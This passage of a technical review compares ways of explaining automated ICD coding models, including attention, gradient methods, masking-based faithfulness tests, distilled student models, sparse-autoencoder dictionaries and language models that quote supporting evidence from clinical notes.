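where αₙ is the weight, xₙ the embedding, f the output for the code, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Suppose a comma has a weight of 0.30 and a gradient score of 0.02, while "endocarditis" has 0.20 and 0.40. Attention ranks the comma first, but the products are 0.006 and 0.08.

The table gives the results for the ordinary model, which learned only from codes. Overlap is the token F1 between the highlight and the coders' marks. Each figure is the mean over ten seeds, with the standard deviation.

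| Method | Overlap F1 (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.4 ± 0.1 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.08 |
| Attention | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 0.82 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.07 |
| Attention rollout | 3.1 ± 0.2 | 0.39 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.08 |
| Attention times its gradient | 34.8 ± 5.0 | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 0.28 ± 0.06 |
| Input times gradient | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 0.17 ± 0.03 |
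| Integrated gradients | 31.9 ± 3.2 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.19 ± 0.04 |
| DeepLIFT | 31.2 ± 1.5 | 0.76 ± 0.02 | 0.18 ± 0.03 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |

Attention did far better than chance. Masking up to 100 random tokens lowered a prediction's probability by 3% on average, while masking up to 100 of the tokens with the most attention lowered it by 82%. For the average to be that high, the typical prediction must have lost half its probability within the first 40 or so masked tokens, in a note of a couple of thousand. This is better evidence for attention highlights in coding than the 2019 experiments, because the model was trained on thousands of codes and the test changed the words themselves.

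Attention did better than the gradient methods on one test because its top tokens mattered more to the prediction, but it did worse on the other because its top 100 left out tokens that the model needed and the gradient methods included. AttInGrad beat attention on all three measures, so there is little reason to show the raw attention weights when AttInGrad is available. AttInGrad was still slightly worse than the gradients alone on sufficiency.

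The algebra of CAML and its successors suggested ranking positions by attention weight times value. For PLM-CA, multiplying attention by its gradient nearly does this, apart from the sign. This method did no better than the plain weight on overlap or comprehensiveness and about equally well on sufficiency. This is probably because weight times value describes hidden vectors, while the test masks words. Multiplying attention by the gradient with respect to the embeddings, which follows a word's influence back through the encoder, did help.

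Three other methods, which mask words and fit scores to the changes in output, were too slow for the full comparison. LIME and KernelSHAP took around 45 minutes per note on a high-end graphics processor, too long for a coder who has seven minutes for a case, so Edin and colleagues tried them on one trained copy of the model. On that copy, LIME had an overlap of 36.1, compared with 38.3 for attention and 39.9 for AttInGrad.

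### Punctuation, seeds and missed codes

Attention often ranked tokens without letters or digits highly, such as punctuation and line breaks. These tokens made up 32.2% of all tokens in the test summaries but only 5.8% of those inside the coders' marks. Edin and colleagues measured how many of the top five tokens were of this kind in each of the ten trained copies. Copies with more of them had clearly worse attention highlights, judged by both the coders' marks and comprehensiveness. The correlation between the number of these tokens and comprehensiveness was −0.86 for attention, −0.83 for AttInGrad, and zero for input times gradient.

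When they set the scores of these tokens to zero, the overlap for attention rose from 36.5 to 40.2, closing most of the original gap with AttInGrad. AttInGrad itself rose from 41.5 to 42.4, so it must do more than filter punctuation. They reported this change only for overlap. A hospital could easily apply the filter to make the highlights look better, but the attention layer might still be getting its information from the hidden punctuation.

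The scores also varied between copies, about three times more for attention and AttInGrad than for the gradient methods. Edin and colleagues suspect that the encoder stores contextual information in different tokens depending on the seed. The copies were almost equally accurate at coding, with a micro-F1 of 67.7 ± 0.3, so choosing among them by accuracy would not help a developer find the one with the better highlights.

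The same storage could help explain attention's weaker sufficiency. In the complete note, a full stop may contain information about a nearby drug name. Once the program masks the drug name, the full stop contributes nothing but still takes up one of the 100 places. Nobody has tested this directly.

Highlights were also worse for codes that the model failed to predict. With attention, the overlap was 27.7 for codes it missed and 39.6 for codes it found. The highlight was empty, because no token's weight reached the threshold, in 47.2% of missed cases and 9.1% of found ones. With AttInGrad, the overlap was 35.7 for missed codes and 43.9 for found ones, and the share of empty highlights fell to 8.9% and 0.2%. This is mostly a problem for software that looks up the evidence for codes a person has already assigned, rather than software that shows only predicted codes.

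Masking tests don't need marks, so researchers could run them on the wrongly predicted codes that the overlap figures exclude. With enough computing time, they could also use all 3,372 summaries in the MIMIC-III test set instead of 61.

### Training on marked evidence and training for robustness

Edin and colleagues trained four more versions of PLM-CA, each with ten seeds. One used supervised attention, the method from the MDACE study that pushes the attention weights toward the coders' marks. The other three used no marks and were trained to be robust, meaning that small changes to the input should not change the prediction. The researchers hoped that a robust model would rely less on irrelevant tokens, which would then disappear from its explanations.

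Input gradient regularization adds the size of the gradient to the usual coding penalty:

L + λ ‖∂L/∂X‖

Here L is the coding penalty and X the token embeddings. Training then favors models whose penalty changes little when an embedding changes.

Projected gradient descent searches for the small noise in the embeddings that damages the predictions most, and the model is trained on both the clean and the noisy version of each note.

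Token masking uses two copies of a trained model. For each batch, it searches for a mask that hides as many tokens as possible without changing the output much. These masks hid around 90% of the tokens. It then trains one copy to give the same output on the masked note as on the full note, while keeping that copy's predictions close to the other's.

| Training | Micro-F1 on codes | Attention: overlap / sufficiency | Input times gradient: overlap / sufficiency | AttInGrad: overlap / sufficiency |
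|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.7 | 36.6 / 0.29 | 31.6 / 0.17 | 41.5 / 0.22 |
| Supervised attention | 67.5 | 42.2 / 0.42 | 32.0 / 0.26 | 43.0 / 0.34 |
| Input gradient regularization | 68.0 | 37.7 / 0.23 | 33.0 / 0.14 | 41.2 / 0.17 |
| Projected gradient descent | 68.1 | 35.4 / 0.28 | 31.4 / 0.17 | 39.3 / 0.21 |
| Token masking | 68.1 | 37.0 / 0.24 | 33.1 / 0.15 | 41.9 / 0.18 |

Supervised attention raised the overlap of the attention highlights by 5.6 points but that of the gradient highlights by only 0.4. Edin and colleagues argue that every explanation method should have improved if the model had learned to use the evidence that coders use. They suspect that the training mainly makes the weights a better explanation without changing how the model reaches its predictions. The gradient result is good support for this, because the extra penalty acts directly on the weights and not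 on anything a gradient method displays.

The robust models coded as accurately as the ordinary one, but their highlights improved little. Input gradient regularization and token masking raised the gradient methods' scores by one or two points, and projected gradient descent made almost no difference. Edin and colleagues then retrained the three robust versions and the ordinary one without the MDACE charts and tested them on 242 summaries. This time input gradient regularization did better with attention, scoring 38.5 against 36.4 for the ordinary model. They attributed the gain to luck, because none of its ten runs happened to produce an outlier. They also could not show that robust models use fewer words. Scores for the robust models were no more concentrated on a few tokens than scores for the ordinary one, though they considered that check inconclusive.

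Their main comparison sets token masking with AttInGrad against the MDACE recipe of supervised attention with raw weights. Overlap with the marked evidence was almost the same, at 41.9 for their method and 42.2 for MDACE, although their model had trained without any. This is useful because marking evidence is expensive and has to be repeated for every new version of the ICD. They also reported sufficiency less than half as high, at 0.18 against 0.42, but this part of the comparison is unreliable.

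### Why scores from two models cannot be compared

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) showed that the way a model combines its inputs limits the AOPC scores that any explanation of it can reach. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average fall in the model's output as tokens are masked one by one. Masking the highest-ranked tokens first gives comprehensiveness, and masking the lowest-ranked first gives sufficiency.

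Two toy models show the problem. Each reads four words, and xₙ is 1 if word n is present and 0 if it is masked:

Model 1: 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

Model 2: 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1.0 when all the words are present, and their coefficients are the true importance of each word, so both have a perfect explanation. Masking the words of model 1 from the most to the least important lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For model 2, the output drops by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. In the opposite order, the average drop is 0.50 for model 1 and 0.35 for model 2. Model 2 scores better on both tests only because it relies mostly on one word.

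Comprehensiveness scores also depend on how the model combines words. If a model outputs 0.7 when word 1 or word 2 is present, plus 0.3 when word 3 or word 4 is present, no ranking of the words can score above 0.60. If each "or" is changed to "and", the best possible score is 0.925. A model probably behaves like the "or" version when a discharge summary names a disease in both the history and the discharge diagnosis, so masking one mention would not change its output, even if the explanation was right to highlight it.

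Real language models differ in the same way. On one set of short reviews, the highest reachable score averaged around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first and far below it for the second. The researchers found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared such scores between models, and argue that those studies' conclusions may need to be re-examined.

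In the table of training methods, supervised attention raised sufficiency scores, where lower is better, by 0.08 to 0.13 for every explanation method, including gradients and attention, except rollout and random scores. The extra training may have led the model to draw on more tokens at once, which would raise the scores without making any explanation less accurate, or the explanations may really be worse. The scores cannot separate these two possibilities, so the rise from 0.29 to 0.42 does not prove that supervised highlights are less faithful. Edin and colleagues criticized earlier robustness research for this kind of comparison, yet they made it between their own models.

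The comparison of methods within the ordinary model is on firmer ground. The remedy in *Normalized AOPC* is to rescale each score between the lowest and highest values that any ranking could reach for that model and text:

normalized score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both toy models then score 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency. Across twelve models, rescaling often changed which model looked more faithful but seldom changed how the methods ranked for a given model. For sufficiency on longer reviews, the rank correlation between the rankings before and after rescaling was 0.97 for methods and 0.47 for models.

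The researchers consider rescaling necessary even between copies of a model that differ only in their random seed. In the coding study, however, the comprehensiveness of input times gradient had a standard deviation of only 0.01 across the ten copies. The limits on the scores each copy could reach probably varied little too, in which case attention's standard deviation of 0.08 reflects differences in the attention weights.

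Finding the two limits exactly requires trying every possible order of the tokens. A faster search builds the orders one token at a time and keeps only the best few at each step, typically five. Keeping B orders for a text of N tokens still takes about B × N² runs of the model. For a discharge summary of 2,000 tokens and B = 5, that is 20 million runs for a single code. The search took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens, which scales to roughly ten hours for the summary. No study of coding models appears to have run this search.

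Long notes don't avoid the problem either. The researchers noticed that rescaling mattered less for longer texts, and they suspect this is because most masking steps in those texts hide words that the model ignores. The coding study stopped at 100 tokens, so it left out most of those steps.

### Notes unlike anything in the training data

A summary with 95% of its tokens masked is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's output may change because the input is strange, whether or not the masked words mattered. This is an old objection to masking tests, and the problem may have affected Edin and colleagues' results. GPT-2, one of their models, has no mask token, so they used the end-of-text token instead. Its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores were similar, and they speculate that the misplaced tokens disturbed the output regardless of which words were replaced.

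The random scores for PLM-CA remove much of the objection to comprehensiveness. Masking up to 100 random tokens, around 5% of a typical note, lowered the probability by only 3%, so the mask tokens themselves do little harm. The objection applies more strongly to sufficiency, which masks nearly everything. The random score of 0.92 could mean that the evidence was gone or that the model could not make sense of the note. But when the tokens that input times gradient ranked highest were left unmasked, the model kept 83% of its original probability on average, so it can evidently still work on a note that is almost all masks if the right words remain.

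*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition of faithfulness, with two conditions. The scores must predict what happens when someone intervenes on the input, and the model must have been trained on the kind of altered input that the intervention produces. By that definition, a masking test is valid only for a model trained on masked text.

One of the five versions of PLM-CA, trained with token masking, comes close to meeting this condition because around 90% of the tokens in its training notes were hidden. Its comprehensiveness was 0.82 for attention, 0.76 for input times gradient and 0.86 for AttInGrad, and its sufficiency was 0.24, 0.15 and 0.18 in the same order. The methods rank as they do for the ordinary model, so unfamiliar inputs probably don't explain attention's mixed result. Token masking is another reason not to compare this model's sufficiency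 with that of the others, because it trained the model on notes much like those in the test.

The tests may also favor methods that work similarly, because masking words and recording the change in the prediction is itself a way of scoring words. LIME and KernelSHAP would benefit most, but they are not in the faithfulness comparison. The concern is weaker for a comparison of attention with gradients, because neither method masks words.

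### Later tests, including MIMIC-IV

*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* extended masking tests to CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD in 2025. It used MIMIC-III and the ICD-10 part of MIMIC-IV, each with all codes and with only the 50 most frequent. The tests either deleted the tokens with the most attention or kept only those tokens, then measured the relative fall in precision@8 for all codes and in precision@5 for the 50 most frequent.

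When given only the 200 tokens it weighted most heavily, 11% to 16% of the input, PLM-ICD lost about 10% of its precision with 50 codes and 25% with all codes. Deleting the most heavily weighted tokens reduced LAAT's performance the most on three of the four datasets. PLM-ICD lost less than LAAT, and on MIMIC-III it also lost less than CAML.

The researchers credit PLM-ICD's pretraining, which they think helps it find evidence in the remaining text. Its weights could also have marked less of the text it relied on. The toy models show why comparing three architectures cannot settle this. The researchers also trained each architecture with a single seed and did not rescale the scores. Precision can miss changes in the predictions, because a code can lose half its probability and stay among the top eight. Deleting words, unlike masking them, also brings distant words together, so CAML's ten-word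 filters would cover phrases that are not in the original note.

The study also had an annotator with a medical degree mark all the supporting text in 150 MIMIC-IV summaries, while a second annotator checked a sample. On 64 of these summaries, the 200 most heavily weighted tokens overlapped very little with the marked text. Token F1 was 3.1 for CAML, 5.0 for LAAT and 4.3 for PLM-ICD. The researchers concluded that the models' highlights do not match human explanations. The scores are low partly because 200 tokens were highlighted for every code, so even a perfect choice by PLM-ICD would have scored only about 13. Still, the text that preserves most of a model's precision can evidently be quite different from the text a person marks as evidence.

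*ShifaMind*, the 2026 model tested on 50 MIMIC-IV codes, measures influence through medical concepts instead of words. Each of its 160 concepts, such as fever, low blood pressure and insulin, has its own attention over the note, and the code predictions depend on the combined result. Clinicians see a score for each concept, but a separate part of the network computes these scores, and the predictions don't use them. Setting the displayed score for fever to zero would therefore change no prediction. In the ordinary concept model the researchers built for comparison, the displayed scores are the only input to the predictions, so a reviewer could trust that they affect the codes. That model's macro-F1 was 16.4, against 71.2 for *ShifaMind*.

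### Methods that trace influence through the encoder

Since 2023, researchers have developed methods that trace a word's influence through every layer of a transformer, and so account for the context mixing that final-layer weights don't capture. Edin and colleagues suggested that such methods might suit ICD coding better than rollout did. They gave DecompX as an example, which splits each layer's calculation into contributions from each input token.

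In *Normalized AOPC*, DecompX was the best method on the longer reviews, although LIME and integrated gradients seemed better on a sentence-pair task. DecompX's results depended heavily on the model. After rescaling, its comprehensiveness on longer reviews was 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews. The researchers suspect that some models process text in ways that break assumptions of current attribution methods, such as that words act independently. PLM-CA's encoder belongs to the RoBERTa family, so DecompX might perform worse there, though one film-review model is weak evidence about a model trained on medical notes.

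*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) presents Gradient Interaction Modifications, a method that changes the backward pass of a transformer. When two positions contain the same evidence and one loses influence, softmax moves weight to the other, so the output barely changes and the gradient for both can be close to zero. Repeated diagnoses would make this common in discharge summaries. The method reduces the effect by making the attention weights more even during the backward pass. It also treats the divisor in each normalization step as a constant, much as one must do to split PLM-CA's logit by position. Where the network multiplies several quantities, the method divides the gradient by the number of quantities.

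The method takes about as much computation as the standard gradient technique it modifies, so running it on a whole discharge summary should be feasible. The researchers used it to find which internal connections of a language model produce a given behavior. No one appears to have tried it or DecompX on a model that assigns ICD codes.

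## Other sources of explanation for code predictions

Attention, gradients and AttInGrad all score the tokens of a note using the coding model's own calculations. Researchers have also sought explanations by training simple models to imitate a coding model, by extracting a dictionary of medical concepts from its hidden vectors, and by asking language models to quote the supporting text.

### Student models

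Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, proposed training a second model simple enough to read. They trained this student to reproduce the probabilities of the coding model, its teacher, without using the codes that the hospital assigned. Their first teacher was DR-CAML, the variant of CAML that uses code descriptions. In a revised paper, *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2022), they added HAN, a recurrent network without label-wise attention, and TransICD, a transformer with label-wise attention that they could run only on the 50 most frequent codes.

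Each code has its own student, which counts the words of the note and ignores their order:

ln p̂ₗ = aₗ + Σ θₗ(w) · count(w)

Here p̂ₗ is the student's estimate of the teacher's probability for code l, θₗ(w) is the weight of word w for that code, and aₗ is a constant. Because the student predicts the logarithm of the probability, each occurrence of a word multiplies the estimate by a fixed factor, which is about 2 for a weight of 0.7. Training penalizes large weights, which pushes many of them to zero.

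To explain a prediction, a program picks the four-word stretch of the note with the highest average weight and shows it in the format used in the 2018 CAML study. Each word has the same weight in every note, so a developer can also list the words that count for or against a code without choosing a particular note. Attention weights don't allow this because they exist only for a particular note.

Wood-Doughty and colleagues contrast the student's 50,000 parameters with CAML's six million, but each code has its own student of that size, so the 8,922 students together can have up to about 446 million weights. Each student is easy to read on its own and trains within minutes on an ordinary processor.

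The researchers call a student faithful if its outputs on new notes match the teacher's. As a baseline, they trained logistic regression on the hospital's codes, with no access to the teacher. The table shows how well the student's and the baseline's probabilities matched the teacher's ranking (Spearman's correlation, where 1 means the same order) and how well their yes-or-no decisions matched the teacher's.

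| Teacher | Rank correlation: student | Rank correlation: baseline | Micro-F1 against teacher: student | Micro-F1 against teacher: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-CAML | 0.79 | 0.04 | 41.6 | 35.3 |
| HAN | 0.74 | 0.20 | 45.4 | 51.1 |
| TransICD (top 50 codes) | 0.84 | 0.59 | 59.2 | 58.0 |

The 2021 paper reports a Spearman correlation with DR-CAML of 0.498 and a Pearson correlation of 0.794, and the 2022 paper swaps the two values. The 2022 values are more likely to be right, because both papers report a Kendall correlation of 0.608, and Kendall correlations are usually lower than Spearman correlations.

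The students rank probabilities much as their teachers do, but they often make different decisions. The baseline matched the HAN teacher's decisions better than the student did. These differences come partly from the fixed threshold of 0.5, since a student's outputs need not behave like probabilities. The students' reported AUC-ROC scores are at least 96% against every teacher, but this measure makes results look too good when most codes are absent from most notes.

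DR-CAML and its student also differ on a measure that doesn't use a threshold. On average, the hospital had assigned 70.1% of DR-CAML's eight most probable codes, compared with 48.3% of the student's. DR-CAML therefore had 1.7 more correct codes per note, so the two lists must differ by at least that many codes on average. For those codes, the student's explanation is for a different prediction from DR-CAML's.

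A student could match the teacher's outputs perfectly and still reach them in a different way. In the invented pneumonia case from the start, the teacher relied on two antibiotics. Most notes that mention those antibiotics as treatment for pneumonia also name the disease, so a student could put its weight on the disease name and still match the teacher on nearly every note. Its explanation would then highlight the disease name instead of the antibiotics. A student that ignores word order also has to handle "no evidence of pneumonia" by adding up the weights of four separate words, while CAML's filters can treat the phrase as a unit. The researchers did not test whether the teacher's predictions depend on the student's top words, which they could have done by masking those words and running the teacher again.

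They suggest checking that the student's prediction matches the teacher's in a particular case before using the student to explain it. This would catch cases where the two predictions differ, but not cases where the student makes the same prediction based on different words.

### Whether the student's explanations look right

To assess plausibility, Wood-Doughty and colleagues obtained the physician's ratings from the 2018 CAML study, but the file no longer recorded which method had produced each snippet. They trained a classifier on the ratings to predict whether the physician would have accepted a new snippet. The classifier was 67.2% accurate on held-out snippets, compared with roughly 55% for always predicting rejection.

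In the 2021 paper, the classifier accepted 65 of the student's 99 snippets and 48 of DR-CAML's, a statistically significant difference. In the 2022 paper, the student's count was 52, while the counts for DR-CAML and the other methods that appear in both papers were unchanged. When the researchers allowed for the classifier's errors, they found the methods essentially indistinguishable.

The papers also help clarify whether the "informative" snippets counted in 2018 include the "highly informative" ones. They report that the physician accepted 42% and 45% of snippets. The 2018 counts give 43% if they do and 61% if they do not. The physician therefore almost certainly accepted 46 snippets from attention and 48 from matching the code's title.

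The examples show that the student can make mistakes. For a major depression code, DR-CAML's attention selected a passage with "suicide attempt" and "depression", while the student selected one saying that psychiatry had evaluated the patient. For hemorrhoids, however, attention selected a passage about a colonoscopy that found nothing, while the student selected the word "hemorrhoids" in the medical history.

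Kim and colleagues provide better evidence because they had people rather than a classifier judge the explanations. They distilled a student of the same kind, and professional coders accepted most of the attention snippets but fewer than one in ten of the student's snippets. Their teacher was a different transformer, but the gap is too wide to support the idea that students generally explain codes as convincingly as attention does.

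### Dictionary features

Attention sometimes highlights words with no medical meaning. In an example from *Beyond Label Attention*, the model gave a high weight to "and" for the code 998.59, postoperative wound infection. The researchers suspected that the hidden vector at "and" contained information about the wound.

A hidden vector is hard to read directly. The encoder of PLM-ICD, which they studied, has 768 numbers per token but has to represent far more than 768 medical concepts. Each number therefore takes part in representing many unrelated ones. Dictionary learning tries to undo this by rewriting each vector as a sum of a few items from a much longer list. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that the researchers train on the hidden vectors after the coding model is finished:

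f = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b) + c)

ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

penalty = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first line turns the hidden vector h into 6,144 numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative one with zero. Each resulting number fᵢ is the activation of one dictionary feature. The second line rebuilds h by adding up the directions dᵢ, each weighted by its fᵢ. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the fᵢ, so most of them are zero for any given token.

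Suppose the vector at "and" splits into 3 units of a feature for poor wound healing and 1 unit of a feature for lists. If the output vector β has a dot product of 0.8 with the first feature's direction and −0.1 with the second's, the token's value for the infection code is 3 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 2.3, ignoring the constant b. The wound feature contributes 2.4 and the list feature −0.1, so the wound feature explains the highlight on "and".

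The features have no names at first, so a program collects the tokens where each one is most active to find out what it represents. One feature, for instance, is active on "atrial fibrillation", "afib" and "a fib". To link a feature to codes, the program subtracts it from the hidden vectors, replacing h with h − fᵢdᵢ, and records which codes lose the most probability. Each dictionary entry lists the feature's typical tokens and these codes.

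### What the highlighted stop words contain

The researchers collected 12,891 stop words (common words such as "and" or "the") that each had a high weight for a particular code. For each stop word, they checked whether that code was among the ten codes listed for any of the word's most active features. The code was listed for 91% of the stop words, compared with 37% when random directions replaced the learned dictionary.

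This is the most direct evidence so far for Edin and colleagues' suspicion that encoders store context in tokens that mean little themselves. But the test was lenient, because it counted the top 3.5% of features as active, up to 215 of the learned dictionary's 6,144. The random dictionary appears to have had only about 770 features, judging by the counts in another experiment, so at most 27 could qualify. The learned dictionary may therefore have had up to eight times as many chances to list the right code.

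The result also doesn't show which part of the note the information came from. A reviewer who sees "and" labeled "wound healing" knows what the vector contains but still has to find the passage about the wound.

A second experiment measured how precisely the features account for a prediction. It took the tokens with the top 5% of attention weights for a note's most probable code and removed either their whole vectors or only their dictionary features. Removing a good explanation should greatly lower the probability of that code and change the probabilities of other codes little.

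| What the program removed | Fall for the most probable code | Total change for all other codes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vectors of highlighted tokens | 0.834 | 2.64 | 0.316 |
| Dictionary features of highlighted tokens | 0.837 | 2.57 | 0.326 |
| Dictionary features of all tokens | 0.878 | 183.5 | 0.005 |

Removing features was about 3% more precise than removing whole vectors, a small gain for an extra network. Removing features throughout the note, without using attention to select tokens, disturbed all the other codes. The method therefore still depends on attention to choose the tokens, and the dictionary adds a description of what they contain.

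Many of the features are also hard to understand. In an odd-one-out test, the researchers showed a licensed physician and a medical trainee four tokens that strongly activate a feature and one that does not, all in context. Guessing would find the odd one 20% of the time. The experts found it for 49% of the features from the autoencoder described here and 56% of those from a variant, compared with 41% to 45% for simpler ways of splitting the vectors. The researchers also ran the test on a larger set with a language model, which found the odd token for 46% of the dictionary features. With the tokens that label-wise attention weights most heavily for each code, it succeeded for 58% of the codes. The top tokens from label-wise attention also scored higher for similarity in meaning. The comparison is not quite fair, because the codes already have names and training examples.

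The dictionary takes a few hours to build and then 0.04 seconds per note to use. It also loses some information. Replacing the hidden vectors with reconstructions lowered the model's F1 from 0.262 to 0.258. Some concepts that the model uses may also have no feature in the dictionary.

### DILA puts the dictionary inside the attention layer

The same researchers went a step further in a second paper. Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *DILA*, made the features part of the coding model. In LAAT and PLM-ICD, a non-linear step with no readable meaning comes between a token's vector and its attention score. DILA replaces it with a table M that has a row for each feature and a column for each code:

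A = softmax(FM)

F holds the activation of every feature at every token, and the softmax runs over the tokens for each code. If a token has an activation of 2 for a feature about falls, and the entry in M linking that feature to a head-injury code is 0.5, the feature adds 1 to the token's score for that code. The researchers set the starting values in M by passing the official code descriptions through the autoencoder, then train the autoencoder and the coding model together.

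A developer can read a column of M to see which features increase the attention weights for a code in any note. For diabetes codes, the strongest features concern low blood sugar, obesity, abnormalities of the pancreas and diabetes itself. But DILA uses M only to compute the weights. It then uses those weights to average the original dense vectors, and a separate output layer scores the result. The features therefore explain why a token received a large weight, but not how much it contributed to the code's score.

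Two medical experts took the odd-one-out test on 100 features. They found the odd one out for 67% and 69% of DILA's features, and for 43% and 42% of the 768 numbers in PLM-ICD's attention layer. In a test closer to actual use, the experts saw a feature and chose which of two sets of codes the model linked it to. They were right 73% and 69% of the time with DILA, and 65% and 60% with PLM-ICD. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. They made some of their errors because the model had learned a wrong link, such as one between athlete's foot and ovarian cancer.

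Wu and colleagues also set the entries of M for a note's most probable code and the note's active features to zero. The code's probability fell by 0.954 on average, and no other code's probability changed. The second result follows from the design, because each column of M affects a single code, though they present it as a sign of precision. When all the active entries in a column are zero, every token has the same score, and the code's summary becomes a plain average of the note. The drop in probability therefore shows that a model with thousands of codes can depend heavily on its attention weights, which the 2019 experiments had left open for coding models.

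The links were readable but not easy to repair. The model often wrongly predicted a code for injections of drugs that stop blood clotting, and one of the top features for that code concerned trisomy, a chromosome disorder. Removing the wrong links cut false positives from 164 to 158 but raised false negatives from 66 to 68.

DILA was about as accurate as PLM-ICD trained under the same conditions, with a micro-F1 of 54.9 against 54.6 on the clean MIMIC-III split. Both scores are about five points below PLM-ICD's in the 2023 replication, a gap the researchers attribute to their smaller training batches. Explaining a note with DILA took under a tenth of a second, compared with 62 minutes for KernelSHAP.

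### Asking a language model for the evidence

A language model can explain a code by quoting the note, so the explanation needs no interpretation. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, which appeared at a conference in March 2026, compares supporting text from the attention weights of CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD, from a language model, and from an existing dataset in which annotators had linked phrases to entries in a medical vocabulary. The researchers converted those entries to ICD-10.

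The researchers gave the language model the note, one code and its description, and asked for the exact spans related to that code. They repeated the instruction to keep the original wording three times, but the model still sometimes changed it, so a program searched the note for the closest match to each quotation. The program scored each candidate passage by adding the share of the quotation's words found in the passage to the share of the passage's words found in the quotation. For example, the quotation "diagnosis type 2 diabetes" and the passage "diagnosis diabetes" would score 2/4 + 2/2 = 1.5. The program kept only matches that scored above 1.7.

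The table compares each source with the text that the study's annotators marked in MIMIC-IV summaries.

| Source | Exact span F1 | Token F1 | Position-independent token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2-Flash | 21.6 | 30.1 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 18.6 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| Vocabulary links | 10.3 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| LAAT attention, top 200 tokens | 0.7 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| PLM-ICD attention, top 200 tokens | 0.5 | 4.3 | 8.8 |
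| CAML attention, top 200 tokens | 0.1 | 3.1 | 6.5 |

Highlighting a fixed 200 tokens lowers attention's scores, while the language models had no fixed amount to quote. In a separate test on the top 50 codes, highlighting 50 tokens raised PLM-ICD's token F1 to 9.5, still far behind the language models. A threshold tuned on notes with marked evidence would probably help more, since Edin and colleagues measured far higher overlap on MDACE with such a threshold, although they used a different model and the marked evidence was shorter. The language models probably do match human evidence better, but by a smaller margin than this table shows.

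Human annotators also disagree. On a sample of codes from 13 summaries, the second annotator's marks had a token F1 of 53.3 and a span F1 of 31.6 against the first annotator's. When the researchers added examples of human marks for the five most common codes to the prompt, Gemini's token F1 on those codes rose by half on average. For high blood pressure, it rose from 27.0 to 53.8. Part of the gain comes from learning the annotators' habits, including bad ones. Their examples for long-term use of anticoagulants include aspirin and Plavix, which have their own ICD-10 codes.

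The scores measure only plausibility. The researchers ran their masking tests, on both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, only with attention highlights, not with the language model's quotations. The quotations also had no prediction to explain, because the prompt supplied a code that the hospital had already assigned. Gemini's task was like that of a coder asked to justify a code on a bill. A hospital could run Gemini alongside any coding model, but the quotations would not explain how that model works.

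The researchers also used Gemini's quotations as training data. Training PLM-ICD's attention weights to match them raised token F1 only from 9.5 to 10.6 and barely changed coding accuracy. In another experiment, they trained a transformer to label each token with the code it supports, or with none. The spans it marked matched the annotators' better than Gemini's did, with a span F1 of 26.5 against 18.2. This model assigns a code only by labeling some words with it, but the label on a word can still depend on neighboring words. Its macro-F1 on the codes was 53.5, compared with 61.1 for a PLM-ICD trained on the same amount of data.

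### Writing the evidence before the code

In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to predict codes along with the evidence for them. For each finding, the model copies a passage from the note, then writes the code and its official description. It learned what counts as evidence from about 200,000 short passages paired with codes, most of them extracted or written by a larger language model. It then learned to work through whole documents from only 248 examples.

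On the MDACE test charts, 98.9% of the quotations occur word for word in the notes. Most of the rest contain small slips, such as "Macrosytosis" for "Macrocytosis" or "ventricular fibrillation" for "vfib". The researchers report that 74.5% of the quotations overlap a human mark by at least one token. For 54.2%, the shared tokens make up more than half of the tokens in the two spans combined. "Renal failure" passes this test against a mark on "acute renal failure" (2/3), but "peptic" fails against "peptic ulcer disease" (1/3).

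A program can easily check that a quotation appears in the note, and a coder can judge whether it supports the code, but neither check shows that the quotation caused the prediction. When the model writes the code, its input includes the whole note as well as the passage it copied. In the pneumonia case, it could copy "concern for pneumonia" but predict the code because of the antibiotics. Writing the evidence first allows the quotation to influence the code, which was impossible when Gemini received the code in the prompt, but the prediction may still not depend on the quotation.

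The overlap with human marks doesn't settle this either, because the model learned to produce such marks from its training documents, as in supervised attention. The closest thing to a causal result comes from an experiment with only the 248 documents, where including the evidence in the training text raised micro-F1 from 36.8 to 43.9. Learning to find evidence appears to help the model code, but the gain is an average over the test set, so we can't tell from it what caused any particular code.

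Two simple tests would help show whether the quotations influence the codes. One would delete the quoted passage from the note and run the model again, as in a comprehensiveness test. The other would leave the note alone, replace the quotation with an unrelated passage just before the model writes the code, and see whether the code changes. If it never did, the quotations would have no influence on the codes. Zhang and colleagues ran neither test, and no published study appears to have run them on a language model that assigns ICD codes.

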